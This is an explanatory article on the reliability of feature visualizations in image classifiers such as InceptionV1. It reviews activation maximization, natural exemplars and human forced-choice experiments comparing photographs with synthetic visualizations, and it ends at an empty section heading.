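# How reliable are feature visualizations? Human prediction studies and manipulation tests

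## What feature visualizations are and what it means to rely on them

Feature visualization is a method for studying neural networks that recognize images. A researcher picks one small part of a network, and a program builds an image from scratch that makes this part respond as strongly as possible. The image, also called a feature visualization, often contains something a person can recognize, such as fur, a car wheel or a curve bending to the left. The researcher then infers from the image what the part detects. Much of what people believe about the inside of vision networks rests on such inferences, and since about 2020 several research groups have tested how reliable they are.

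### Layers, units and activations

An image classifier takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each category on a fixed list. Most of the work on feature visualization has used one classifier, InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) described the network, which set a new state of the art in that year's ImageNet competition, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. The network is small and dated by today's standards, but researchers still use it, partly because so many people have already studied it in detail. Distill, an online journal that published much of the early work, counted around 10,000 distinct neurons in it, few enough for a group of people to examine one by one.

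The network receives a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers (red, green and blue for each pixel), and passes it through 22 layers with learned weights. Nearly all of these are convolutional layers. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the previous layer's output. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds up the results. If the sum is negative, the layer outputs zero instead. Each filter thus produces a map of numbers, called a channel, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Nine "Inception modules" follow the first few layers. Each module applies filters of several sizes side by side and stacks the resulting channels. Interpretability papers label these modules mixed3a to mixed5b. The seventh, mixed4e, outputs 832 channels, each a grid of 14 by 14 numbers.

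A unit is whatever part of the network a researcher wants to explain, usually one channel. (Many papers say "neuron".) Its activation for an image *x* is the channel's average over all positions, so for a unit in mixed4e

$$a(x) = \frac{1}{196}\sum_{p=1}^{196} h_p(x),$$

where $h_p(x)$ is the channel's value at position *p*. One image in, one number out. The question "what does this unit detect?" then becomes a question about which images make that number large.

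### Activation maximization

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed to answer it by optimization. Once training has ended and the weights stay fixed, the activation depends on the image alone, so one can search for the image

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} a(x).$$

The condition under the "max" holds the overall size of the pixel values at a constant ρ. Without a limit like this, a unit in the first layer would have no best image, because its response is linear and doubling every pixel value would double the response.

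No one can solve this equation directly for a unit deep in a network, and so the search proceeds in small steps. It begins with an image of random noise. The program runs the noise through the network and then works backwards, with the same calculus that serves in training, to find the gradient: for each of the 150,528 numbers, how much the activation would rise if that number went up slightly. It moves every number a little in the direction that helps, and repeats:

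$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t},$$

with ε setting the size of the step. Training changes the weights to suit the images, and here the image changes to suit the weights. The procedure stops after a set number of steps, or when the activation no longer rises much. It may well stop at a local maximum, an image that no small change improves although a quite different image would do better. Erhan and colleagues checked for this by starting from nine different noise images, in small networks for handwritten digits and for 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural scenes. To their surprise most starts led to roughly the same pattern.

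On larger networks, the plain recipe gives poor results for another reason. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, show an image optimized for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, another ImageNet classifier. The network classifies the image as a bell pepper, but it looks like colored static to a person. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, suspected that such static comes from the layers that shrink the image, because these create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, but they added that nobody fully understood the effect. The static is closely related to adversarial examples, which are photographs with tiny alterations that make a classifier give a wrong answer.

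The remedy is regularization, which means adding a penalty *R* for images that look unlike photographs:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,\bigl[a(x) - R(x)\bigr].$$

*R* might, for instance, add up the differences between neighboring pixels, which penalizes speckle more than smooth areas. Random transformations also discourage speckle. If the program shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly before each step, speckle that works only in one exact alignment with the filters no longer scores well, while a shape that survives a small shift still does. The recipe of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert runs for 2,560 steps. At each step it shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5 percent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. It also adjusts the image's spatial frequencies instead of its individual pixels, which favors broad structure over fine noise.

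Regularization makes the images far easier to read, but it also raises doubts about them. The static it removes does activate the unit. Researchers reasonably discard that static because it tells them little about photographs, but the penalty they use to remove it reflects a person's idea of how an image ought to look, so the finished picture depends on both the unit and that idea. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked whether the patterns a network is really sensitive to might be ones that people cannot perceive, in which case the pictures would mislead. The problem grows with the strength of the regularization. Some methods search only among images that a second network, trained to generate images, can produce. The results look almost like photographs, but Olah, Mordvintsev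 and Schubert conceded that it can be unclear which parts came from the network under study and which from the generator.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a trade-off between explaining a unit with images that strongly activate it and keeping those images close to the distribution of natural images so that people can interpret them. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) makes a related point about spurious features, which are cues that happen to accompany a category in the training data without belonging to it. A visualization may have to look unnatural to show that a network depends on such a cue, so a more natural-looking visualization is not necessarily more faithful to the network.

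### Natural exemplars, and the case for optimization

A much simpler way to find images that activate a unit is to run a large set of photographs through the network, sort them by the unit's activation and take the ones at the top. These photographs are the unit's natural exemplars, and researchers commonly show nine. They need no regularizer because they are already real images.

Exemplars, the dataset images that strongly activate a unit, can also mislead. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a unit's exemplars show birds on branches, and a viewer cannot tell whether the bird or the branch drives the activation. The dataset may not contain a photograph that would settle the question. A set of nine exemplars may also show only one kind of pattern when the unit responds to several. Zhou and colleagues add that any cutoff for "strongly activating" tends to admit images that barely clear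 it, so a slightly different cutoff can change what the unit appears to detect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) attributes many of these problems to the fact that exemplars show what accompanies a high activation, which may not be what causes it.

The optimization method hardly changed between 2009 and 2017, and most of the new work went into the regularizer. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) lists a penalty on extreme pixel values from 2013, followed in 2015 by smoothness penalties, blurring, random shifts and comparison with patches of real photographs. The aim was largely to make the images legible. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced its regularizers because earlier versions had produced less recognizable images, but a recognizable image isn't necessarily an accurate one. Olah, Mordvintsev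 and Schubert then combined several of these techniques and published visualizations of every channel in InceptionV1. These pictures are the source of the familiar account that a network detects edges first, then textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) repeated that account when it announced the work.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also claimed that optimization separates the things that cause a unit's behavior from those that merely correlate with the causes, and much later work depends on this claim. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued in *Zoom In* that everything in the image is there because it raised the activation, so if curves appear, curves make the unit fire. By this reasoning, the visualization of a bird-detecting unit would not include a branch if branches often appear with birds but don't themselves activate the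 unit.

This is a good argument against mistaking the branch for the bird, but a weaker argument that the picture explains the unit. If a regularizer is used, some of the image is there to satisfy the penalty. The demonstration also covers only one synthetic image, whose activation may be far above anything a photograph produces, so it doesn't establish that the same cause operates in photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert give a case in which a single visualization misleads. For unit 143 of mixed4a, ordinary optimization produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When they optimized several images at once and rewarded them for differing from one another, some had no eyes, and the common element was the texture of fur. The natural exemplars fit this reading, and one of them was a spoon whose color and texture resembled dog fur. Here the optimized images suggested the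 hypothesis and the photographs provided a test of it, which is roughly what *Zoom In* recommends.

### Units with several meanings

Unit 55 of mixed4e is harder to interpret because it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle property that these share. A unit that responds strongly to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. A single image that maximizes its activation can easily leave some of them out. Polysemantic units also make it hard to trace how a network computes, because a connection between two units that each respond to five things could represent any of 25 relationships. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over a combination of units.

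A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network used to separate the mixture. It rewrites one layer's activations as a sum of many "features", each a fixed direction in activation space multiplied by a strength. Researchers train it to reproduce the original activations while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero for any given image, in the hope that each feature will stand for one concept. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied one to a unit that responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split the unit mainly into two features that each responded to a single curve and a leftover feature that responded to both. The leftover feature shrank when Gorton trained for greater sparsity. An autoencoder's reconstructions are imperfect and sometimes poor. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations inside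 the language model GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model performed like one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Sparse autoencoders give researchers new features to interpret in place of a network's units, but not a method for interpreting them. Gorton interprets these features with exemplars and feature visualizations. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) applies activation maximization to the autoencoder feature most active on golf balls and obtains images of dimpled balls. Doubts about visualizations of units therefore also apply to visualizations of autoencoder features.

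### Three meanings of reliability

People may mean different things when they call a feature visualization reliable or unreliable, and each meaning requires its own kind of test.

In one sense, a visualization is reliable if a person who has seen it can predict which new photographs will activate the unit strongly. This depends on the viewer as well as the image. Borowski and colleagues tested this kind of reliability and found that visualizations do help people predict, but natural exemplars help more.

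Reliability can also be judged by processing inside the network, with no human viewer involved. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) reason that if a visualization explains how a network processes photographs of cats, then feeding it back into the network should activate mostly the same units in each layer as those photographs do. If it activates different units, it is evidence about how the network processes the visualization, not about how it processes the photographs.

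The remaining meaning of reliability concerns the link between a unit's visualization and its behavior. Geirhos and colleagues call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualization without changing what the unit does on relevant test images. Their formal definition covers the reverse failure, where a method *m* gives two units *u* and *v* the same visualization, *m(u) = m(v)*, even though they behave differently. Either failure makes it unsafe to infer a unit's behavior from its visualization. Both can happen, since Geirhos and colleagues altered networks to show visualizations of their choosing.

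A visualization can pass one of these tests and fail another. A picture for a "cat" unit might let people pick out the cat photographs, yet activate the unit through combinations of earlier units that no cat photograph activates. For unit 55, the network might process a picture of a cat's face just as it processes photographs of cats, but a viewer might not realize that the unit also responds to cars.

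Success at prediction also doesn't protect against tampering. An experiment with human participants tests the visualizations of the network they are shown, so a high score is not evidence about a network that someone has altered since. Conversely, natural exemplars resist tampering but can still mislead people. Nobody can change a unit's top nine photographs from a given collection without changing its activations on that collection, and the network processes them as ordinary photographs, but a viewer may still wrongly conclude that the unit detects branches.

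## The forced-choice task and what its score depends on

Borowski and colleagues designed a task to test whether people can predict a unit's activations from its visualization, and several later studies have adapted it. In this two-alternative forced choice task, the participant must pick one of two photographs, so guessing is right half the time. The interpretability score is the share of correct answers. It depends not only on the unit or network but also a good deal on which photographs the experimenters picked and what else was on the screen.

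### One trial

Two photographs, the query images, appear in the middle of the screen. One activates the unit strongly and the other weakly. Nine reference images on the right activate the unit strongly, and nine on the left activate it weakly. The reference images are photographs in some trials and feature visualizations in others. (For the left-hand visualizations, the program minimizes the unit's activation instead of maximizing it.) The query images are always photographs, because people mostly want explanations of what a network does with natural images. The participant decides which query image also activates the unit strongly and clicks a 1, 2 or 3 beside it, where 3 means "very confident". The laboratory version has no time limit, and after each answer a colored frame marks the correct image.

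Participants don't need to know what a neural network is. Borowski and colleagues told lay participants that the images on the right were the "favorite images" of a computer program. On the project's web page, they simply ask which of the middle images is more similar to those on the right. A person can therefore answer correctly by matching pictures, without forming an idea of what the unit detects. The experimenters were often surprised that participants had found the right image. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, adapted the task and treated the score as a measure of visual coherence, meaning how reliably people notice a common pattern in the strongly activating images and recognize it in a new one. "Visual coherence" probably describes what the task measures better than "understanding the unit" does.

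The choice of photographs affects the score. The largest study of this kind, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), ranked the roughly 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet's training set by how strongly each activated the unit. The researchers prepared 20 trials per unit and used ten. The top 180 photographs became reference images and the next 20 became query images. The researchers split the 180 into nine groups by rank and gave each trial one photograph from every group, so that no trial received only the most strongly activating photographs. They chose the weakly activating images in the same way from the bottom of the ranking. Every strongly activating query image was among the top 200 photographs, or the top 0.02 percent.

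This makes the task about as easy as it can be, which Borowski and colleagues intended because they wanted an upper bound on how much the reference images could help. They also tested whether the query images alone give away the answer, and found that participants who saw no reference images scored close to chance.

### Whose answers count

The original experiments took place in a darkened room, with each participant's head on a chinrest 60 centimeters from the monitor. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second. The lead experimenter explained the task to each of them in person, and they did practice trials before the real ones. The real trials were mixed with catch trials, in which one query image was a copy of a reference image. Anyone who gets these wrong has probably stopped paying attention. Participants missed 2 of 180 catch trials in the first experiment and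 13 of 736 in the second, so the researchers kept everyone's data.

Comparing whole networks takes tens of thousands of answers, more than a laboratory can supply, so later studies hired crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) first checked whether the laboratory result could be reproduced there, recruiting 130 people for each kind of reference image. Accuracy was 84 percent with natural images and 65 percent with synthetic ones, compared with 92 and 82 percent in the laboratory. Natural images still led to higher accuracy, but both scores fell and the gap between them roughly doubled.

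Changes in procedure, and not only the switch to crowd workers, could have caused the drop. The online version used only some of the original units, gave each person two practice trials after one worked example, and showed each person only one kind of reference image, whereas the laboratory participants had seen both. Scores from different studies are hard to compare directly, because the same units and images may score 0.84 in one setting and 0.92 in another.

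Online experiments also need rules for discarding careless answers. In 2021 the researchers set theirs before collecting any data, so they could not choose cutoffs that favored a particular result. The 2023 study admitted only workers with at least 2,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99 percent. Each had to solve at least five practice trials before starting the 40 real trials and five catch trials. Zimmermann and colleagues excluded workers who missed more than one catch trial, spent under 15 seconds on the instructions, or chose the same position on the screen in more than 90 percent of trials. They also excluded those who finished in less than 135 seconds or took more than 2,500 seconds.

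Of 133,310 responses, 76,000 passed screening. Most of the others failed a quality check, though 10,570 were excluded only because the worker had already taken part. The practice trials screen for skill as well as attention, since a careful person who can't do the task never reaches the real trials. The published scores therefore come from people who have already shown they can do the task, and a random member of the public would presumably do somewhat worse.

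### How precise a score is

In the 2023 study, each unit's score rests on 30 answers: ten different trials, with three people judging each. Suppose that 24 of the 30 are correct, for a score of 0.80. If the unit's true score is the probability *p* that a suitable participant answers correctly, the Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad \hat p=0.80,\; n=30,\; z=1.96,$$

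which runs from about 0.63 to 0.90. At the lower end, people are only modestly better than a coin flip. At the upper end, they almost always get it right. A second unit with 20 correct answers out of 30 would score 0.67, and the difference between the two could easily be luck.

Even this interval is a little too narrow, because it is calculated as if the 30 answers were independent. Three people who judge the same trial see the same photographs, so if the photographs are confusing, all three are likely to answer incorrectly.

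Zimmermann and colleagues chose 30 answers per unit because they were willing to accept a standard deviation of about 0.1 in each unit's score. They were mainly interested in averages over whole networks, where much of the noise cancels out. In a pilot with members of their own laboratory, scores varied between units with a standard deviation of 0.15. If that figure holds generally, the average over the 84 units they sampled from each network has a standard error of 0.15/√84, or about 0.016, and a 95 percent interval of about three percentage points either way. They decided in advance that a difference of ten percentage points between two networks would be practically relevant. The study can detect a difference of that size between networks, but it provides little evidence about whether one particular unit is easier to interpret than another.

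The score doesn't include people's confidence ratings. In the 2023 study, more confident answers were more often correct for almost all the networks when people saw natural reference images, but for two networks at most when they saw feature visualizations. So a person who misreads a visualization may well feel as sure as one who reads it correctly.

### Harder query images

People usually look at a unit's visualization to learn what the unit does in general, but the top 200 photographs out of 1.28 million show only its strongest responses. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with less extreme query images on two networks, ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, and CLIP ResNet-50, a network of the same family trained on 400 million captioned images. They kept the reference images the same. They took the strongly activating query image from the 99th, then the 95th,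 and then the 85th percentile of the unit's activations, and the weakly activating one also became less extreme.

Accuracy fell sharply at the first of these steps and kept falling as the query images became less extreme. With feature visualizations as references, it was close to chance at the 99th percentile, the hardest level the researchers tested with them. Units with high scores in the easy version did not necessarily keep them in the harder ones, though this finding is less secure than the fall in average accuracy because single-unit scores are noisy. By mistake, the difficulty levels shared only 63 of their 80 units, but the pattern was the same for those 63 alone.

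They describe the first step as a slight increase in difficulty. The step is small in percentiles but large in ranks. About 12,800 training photographs activate a unit more strongly than one at the 99th percentile does, whereas the easy query images all came from the top 200. Still, a photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more strongly than 99 out of 100 others do. If a visualization gave people a good understanding of what a unit detects, one would hope they could apply that understanding to such a photograph.

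Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether the harder version is a fair test by looking at histograms of units' activations. If a histogram had a large hump in the middle and a small separate one at the far right, the reference images would all come from the small hump, while the harder query images might come from the large one. The unit might respond to different things in the two humps, so participants could be asked about behavior that the reference images never showed them. The researchers found a single hump that tapered off smoothly. They concluded that the easy and hard query images probably belong to the same kind of behavior, and that the task is fair.

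The check has two weaknesses. It covers only 15 units, all from InceptionV1, while the difficulty experiment used two other networks. A smooth histogram also doesn't show that a unit responds to only one thing. For example, a polysemantic unit could fire for both cat faces and the fronts of cars, with cat faces filling the top 200 places and cars more common further down. The combined histogram could still have no visible gap, but nine cat faces would then be little help in judging a query image of a car.

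But this objection applies to the reference images at least as much as to the task. Researchers use a handful of extreme images to describe what a unit detects, usually without adding that the description applies only to the top 0.02 percent of photographs. If those images are unrepresentative, accuracy should drop, as it did in the experiment. However, a photograph at the 85th percentile may contain only a faint trace of the pattern the unit responds to, and even a person with a perfect description of the unit might miss it. Nobody in the study had such a description, so the scores can't be compared with the best anyone could do.

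### Choosing by elimination

Another difficulty is that participants can sometimes answer correctly without looking at the images on the right of the screen. If the images on the left mostly show corn, for example, and one of the query images also shows corn, the answer must be the other one. Some participants told Borowski and colleagues that the choice was trivial once they had identified the weakly activating query image. The researchers then ran their second experiment partly to see how much the left-hand images contributed, and found that accuracy tended to be higher with them than without them. Colin and colleagues warned in 2024 that the task had a semantic confound, and added a control for it to their own version.

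Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how often people can choose correctly by elimination alone. They kept the weakly activating images on the left but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the exact middle of the ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000, which contain little or no information about what the unit detects. If the score depended only on understanding the unit's preferred pattern, participants should have been right half the time. They were right in 60.0 percent of 2,480 trials for ResNet-50 (95 percent interval 58.1 to 62.0) and in 53.6 percent of 1,840 trials (51.3 to 55.9) for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (a network that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another).

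Elimination is a legitimate way to predict which image activates the unit more, because it uses knowledge of what the unit responds to least. But people don't want that knowledge from a feature visualization, and the rest of the network may not even use it. Borowski and colleagues measured activations before the step that replaces negative values with zero. Photographs at the bottom of the ranking have strongly negative values at that point, but the next layer mostly receives zeros for them, as it does for photographs with mildly negative values. So a participant who has learned what the bottom of the ranking looks like may have learned a distinction that the network discards.

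The baseline also differs between the two networks, at 60 percent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for ViT-B/32. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83 percent and ViT-B/32 80 percent. Colin and colleagues argue that the ranking reverses once each score is compared with its own baseline, because ViT-B/32 is further above its baseline. The arithmetic is right, but subtraction is a doubtful way to compare the networks because it puts ResNet-50 at a disadvantage. ResNet-50 can score at most 40 points above its baseline, while ViT-B/32 can score up to 46.4 points above its own.

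The usual correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests avoids this. Suppose that in a share *k* of trials the participant knows the answer from the strongly activating images, and that in the remaining trials they do as well as the baseline *b*. The expected score *s* is then

$$s = k + (1-k)\,b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k=\frac{s-b}{1-b}.$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to the published figures. Neither paper reports this calculation.

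| Network | Score in 2023 | Baseline in 2026 | Score minus baseline | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.83 | 0.600 | 0.23 | 0.575 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.80 | 0.536 | 0.26 | 0.569 |

Both networks come out at about 0.57, and the reversal disappears. The remaining difference of 0.006 is not meaningful, since uncertainty in the baselines alone could put either figure anywhere between about 0.55 and 0.59. The original ranking also rested on a gap of only three points, well below the ten that Zimmermann and colleagues had called practically relevant. On this evidence, the two networks are about equally interpretable.

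The correction has weaknesses. It assumes that elimination works equally well whether or not people understand the unit, although clear photographs may make both understanding and elimination easier. The scores and baselines also come from different groups of participants. And people who face nine unrelated photographs on the right may rely on the left-hand images more than they would in an ordinary trial, which would make the baselines too high. These problems don't make the raw scores any more reliable, though. Colin and colleagues are right that a given percentage can mean different things for different networks. For their own comparison of newer models, they dropped the forced choice and asked people to click on images or describe features in words.

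The control used photographs as reference images. When the reference images are feature visualizations, the left-hand images are synthetic too, and participants may find it harder to match a query image to them. Easier elimination could therefore explain part of the advantage of natural images over visualizations, but the control doesn't show how much.

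## Natural images against synthetic visualizations

Borowski and colleagues ran two laboratory experiments on InceptionV1. In the second, photographs helped people more than visualizations did even when the screen showed no weakly activating images, so elimination can't be the whole reason for the advantage. The researchers had included photographs as a simple baseline that they expected visualizations to beat, and the result surprised them.

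### The first experiment

The ten participants, who all knew something about convolutional networks, judged 45 units. The researchers chose 36 at random, one from each of the four parallel branches of every Inception module, and picked the other nine because they seemed easy to interpret. Each participant judged every unit three times, once with photographs as references, once with visualizations, and once with no references. The query photographs for a unit changed each time, so nobody could reuse an earlier answer.

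Participants were right in 82 percent of trials with visualizations (± 4 points, two standard errors) and 92 percent with photographs (± 2), so they made fewer than half as many mistakes with photographs. Without references, they were close to chance. On trials they got right, they rated themselves "very confident" far more often with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster on average, so the higher accuracy didn't come from looking longer.

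### Fewer images, and people from outside the field

The second experiment had 23 participants, ten experts and 13 lay people, and used 80 units from five layers. It compared four layouts, which showed either one or nine strongly activating images, with or without the same number of weakly activating ones. The layout with nine of each was the one used in the first experiment. The table gives the published accuracies in percent and those from the online repeat that Zimmermann and colleagues ran in 2021.

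| Experiment | Strongly / weakly activating references | Photographs | Visualizations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, first | 9 / 9 | 92 ± 2 | 82 ± 4 | 10 |
| Laboratory, second | 1 / 0 | 73 ± 4 | 64 ± 5 | 9 |
| Laboratory, second | 9 / 9 | 91 ± 3 | 72 ± 4 | 19 |
| Online repeat | 9 / 9 | 84 ± 3 | 65 ± 3 | 19 |

Photographs helped people more than visualizations did in all four layouts. Increasing the number of images from one to eighteen added 18 points for photographs but only 8 for visualizations.

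The table also suggests that the 82 percent from the first experiment is on the high side. In the second experiment, with the same layout, participants were about as accurate with photographs as before, but ten points less accurate with visualizations. The resulting gap of 19 points is the same as the one online, so the use of crowd workers probably doesn't explain why the online gap was wider than in the first experiment. The cause is unclear. Lay participants don't explain the drop in the laboratory, since they did about as well as the experts. The second experiment used a different set of units, and each person saw only 20 main trials per layout and type of image, which left less time to get used to any one layout. A single estimate of accuracy with visualizations in this task should probably be nearer 70 percent than 80.

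Borowski and colleagues expected experts to do better than lay people but found no significant difference (p = .44). Photographs helped both groups more than visualizations did. With 23 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of expertise. Still, people can do well without knowing what a convolutional network is.

### Units, layers and impressions

Randomly chosen units were slightly harder to interpret than hand-picked ones. The difference was not significant for photographs or visualizations alone, but it was for the two combined (p = .035). A much larger difference would be expected if publications showed only the most attractive examples, which is a common worry about feature visualization. Photographs led to higher accuracy on the hand-picked units too, so an unlucky choice of units doesn't explain why visualizations did worse.

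Depth in the network made little difference either. Accuracy was fairly high in most layers, and in most it was higher with photographs than with visualizations. The first and last Inception modules, mixed3a and mixed5b, seemed a little harder than the rest. The researchers had expected visualizations of early layers to be the easiest, since units there respond to simple things such as stripes and colors, but they were not. For one unit in mixed3a, the photographs made it surprisingly clear that the direction of the stripes mattered, while the lines in the visualizations looked randomly oriented.

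Photographs helped participants more on average, but visualizations helped more for some units. For one mixed5b unit, nine of the ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly with visualizations and only four with photographs. For one mixed4d unit, nine were right with photographs and four with visualizations. These are the extremes among 45 units with ten answers each, so luck probably exaggerates both differences.

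Participants also rated how intuitive they found the visualizations. For each of three units, again chosen to be easy, they saw a set of visualizations next to a set of strongly activating photographs and rated how well the visualizations explained the photographs, on a scale from −100 to +100. The ratings varied greatly between participants and averaged near zero. In the second experiment, participants gave ratings before and after the main trials, and the average rose significantly for only one of the three units. A few participants said in interviews that the visualizations were exhausting to understand, and four said that their first "gut feeling" was more reliable.

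The main result isn't peculiar to InceptionV1. In their 2023 comparison of networks, Zimmermann and colleagues found that photographs helped people more than visualizations in every network for which they had made both. (They made no visualizations for vision transformers, because they knew of no generally accepted method.)

### Is the comparison fair?

Photographs may have an unfair advantage in this task because the query images are photographs too. A small programming error also brought the natural references and queries closer together than Borowski and colleagues had planned, by drawing all of a unit's strongly activating photographs from its top 110 out of 50,000. A participant shown nine references therefore saw photographs from the same narrow group as the correct answer. The references may share backgrounds, lighting and composition with the query image, and a participant can match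 any of these features, which visualizations lack.

Borowski and colleagues gave two replies. First, people mostly want explanations of what a unit does with natural inputs, so natural inputs are the right test. Second, advocates of feature visualization often see an advantage in not restricting the optimizer to natural-looking images, because this supposedly lets it capture more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. If so, the extra precision should help people predict the unit's response to photographs, but it didn't in these experiments.

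The first reply is enough to settle a practical question. Someone who wants to guess which photographs will activate a unit should look at its exemplars before its visualizations, and it doesn't matter whether the exemplars work by fair means or not. (Someone who wants to know how a network responds to unusual or manipulated images can't conclude much from these experiments.)

But it doesn't show that people learn more about what the unit detects. A participant who mistakes a bird detector for a branch detector will still correctly choose a query photograph of a bird on a branch. Participants get the same credit for noticing the cause of an activation as for noticing whatever usually accompanies it, so the task doesn't reward visualizations for separating the two, as they are supposed to.

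This limitation is real, but it doesn't make the visualizations reliable. A query photograph that strongly activates the unit must contain something that causes the activation. A viewer who sees that cause clearly in a visualization should be able to find it in the photograph and choose correctly nearly every time, without relying on incidental details such as branches. Yet people who saw visualizations were wrong in 18 to 28 percent of trials in the fullest layout. Either the visualizations left out a good part of what makes the unit respond to photographs, or people couldn't recognize it. It seems right to judge the method by what it is meant to show, and this limitation is not a good reason to do otherwise.

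It is harder to say how much of the advantage comes from superficial matching. Participants probably weren't just matching object categories. In their 2021 study of partly covered images, which used some of the same units, Zimmermann and colleagues found that few of the natural references had the same ImageNet label as the query image. The references could still have matched the query in color, texture or setting.

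A better test would use query images that don't resemble the exemplars. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) reports roughly this kind of experiment, with 50 units from mixed4e and nearly 300 online participants. For each unit, the researchers searched its 1,000 strongest responses for the image region that the network represented least like the unit's top exemplar, and used that region as the target to be explained. Participants then chose between two new image regions, both similar to the target, only one of which activated the unit. They were right 50.3 percent of the time with no explanation and 55.9 percent of the time with the top exemplar as the explanation.

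So an exemplar helps much less when it doesn't look like the image in question, as we would expect if the objection is right. But the figure isn't directly comparable with the 73 percent achieved with a single photograph in the laboratory, because here the wrong answer was deliberately similar to the right one. The experiment also had no condition with ordinary visualizations, which might have done even worse, so it weakens the case for photographs without showing that visualizations are better.

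### Why visualizations might be harder to use

Perhaps people are less used to feature visualizations than to photographs, which they have seen all their lives. The slower answers and complaints of exhaustion fit this explanation, as does the 2021 study's finding that people who saw only visualizations agreed relatively little with one another on individual trials. Zimmermann and colleagues suggested that people get more consistent information from natural images because they are more familiar with them.

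However, if unfamiliarity were the main problem, experience should help, and there is little sign that it does. Borowski and colleagues divided their experts into people who had used feature visualizations, people who had only read about them and people who knew only the networks. Accuracy with visualizations fell with experience in the first experiment and rose with it in the second, but some of these groups had a single member, so the trends are weak evidence. Even an expert's few hundred hours with such images may be too few to matter.

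The gap may also arise because the nine visualizations of a unit are too much alike. Nine photographs of dogs show different breeds from different angles, so the viewer can work out what they have in common, whereas nine runs of an optimizer may produce nearly the same picture. The researchers tried to prevent this by adding a term that rewards differences between the images, but people still gained less from additional visualizations than from additional photographs. Similarity could therefore explain part of the 19-point gap, but not the nine-point gap when people saw only one image of either kind.

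More variety might not help. Borowski and colleagues looked at the units people found hardest and thought the reference images were too diverse. They also suspected that the diversity term had spoiled some of the visualizations of early layers. An optimizer that has to make nine images differ can do so in ways unrelated to the unit, whereas the differences between photographs come from the world.

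The best-supported explanation is that optimized images are far more extreme than photographs. The visualizations in the first experiment activated their units about ten times as strongly as the most strongly activating photographs. Part of the reason may be that a unit's activation is averaged over all positions. Suppose a dog's snout covers 20 of the 196 positions in mixed4e and the rest of the photograph contributes nothing. An image with snouts at all 196 positions would have an average almost ten times as high, even if each snout activated the unit no more strongly than the one in the photograph. Optimizers do tend to produce such images. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) lists repetitive patterns among the main defects of current visualizations, along with artifacts and features irrelevant to the unit. A picture tiled with snouts gives a viewer little idea of how large the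 snout usually is or what surrounds it.

Borowski and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of stopping the optimizer early, once the image activated the unit about as strongly as a good photograph. The resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful, so matching the activation of a photograph did not make them look more like one.

Changing the network works better. A 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues included a ResNet-50 given adversarial training, which makes a network less sensitive to the tiny alterations that fool ordinary classifiers. This leaves an optimizer fewer ways to raise activations with meaningless static. People did substantially better with this network's visualizations than with the ordinary ResNet-50's, which suggests that the static accounts for some of the difficulty. Photographs still helped far more than either network's visualizations.

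*Feature Accentuation* gives weak evidence in the same direction. Its method exaggerates the relevant feature in a photograph by starting the optimizer from that photograph instead of from noise, with a penalty that keeps the network's early response close to its response to the original. In the experiment described above, people who saw an exaggerated version of the target were right 58.4 percent of the time, compared with 55.9 percent for those who saw the exemplar, a small but statistically significant difference (p = .021). The unfair-advantage problem applies here too, this time in favor of the synthetic image, because the exaggerated image was made from the target, which both query images resembled. The result therefore isn't clean evidence that staying close to photographs makes a synthetic image more informative.

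### Showing both together

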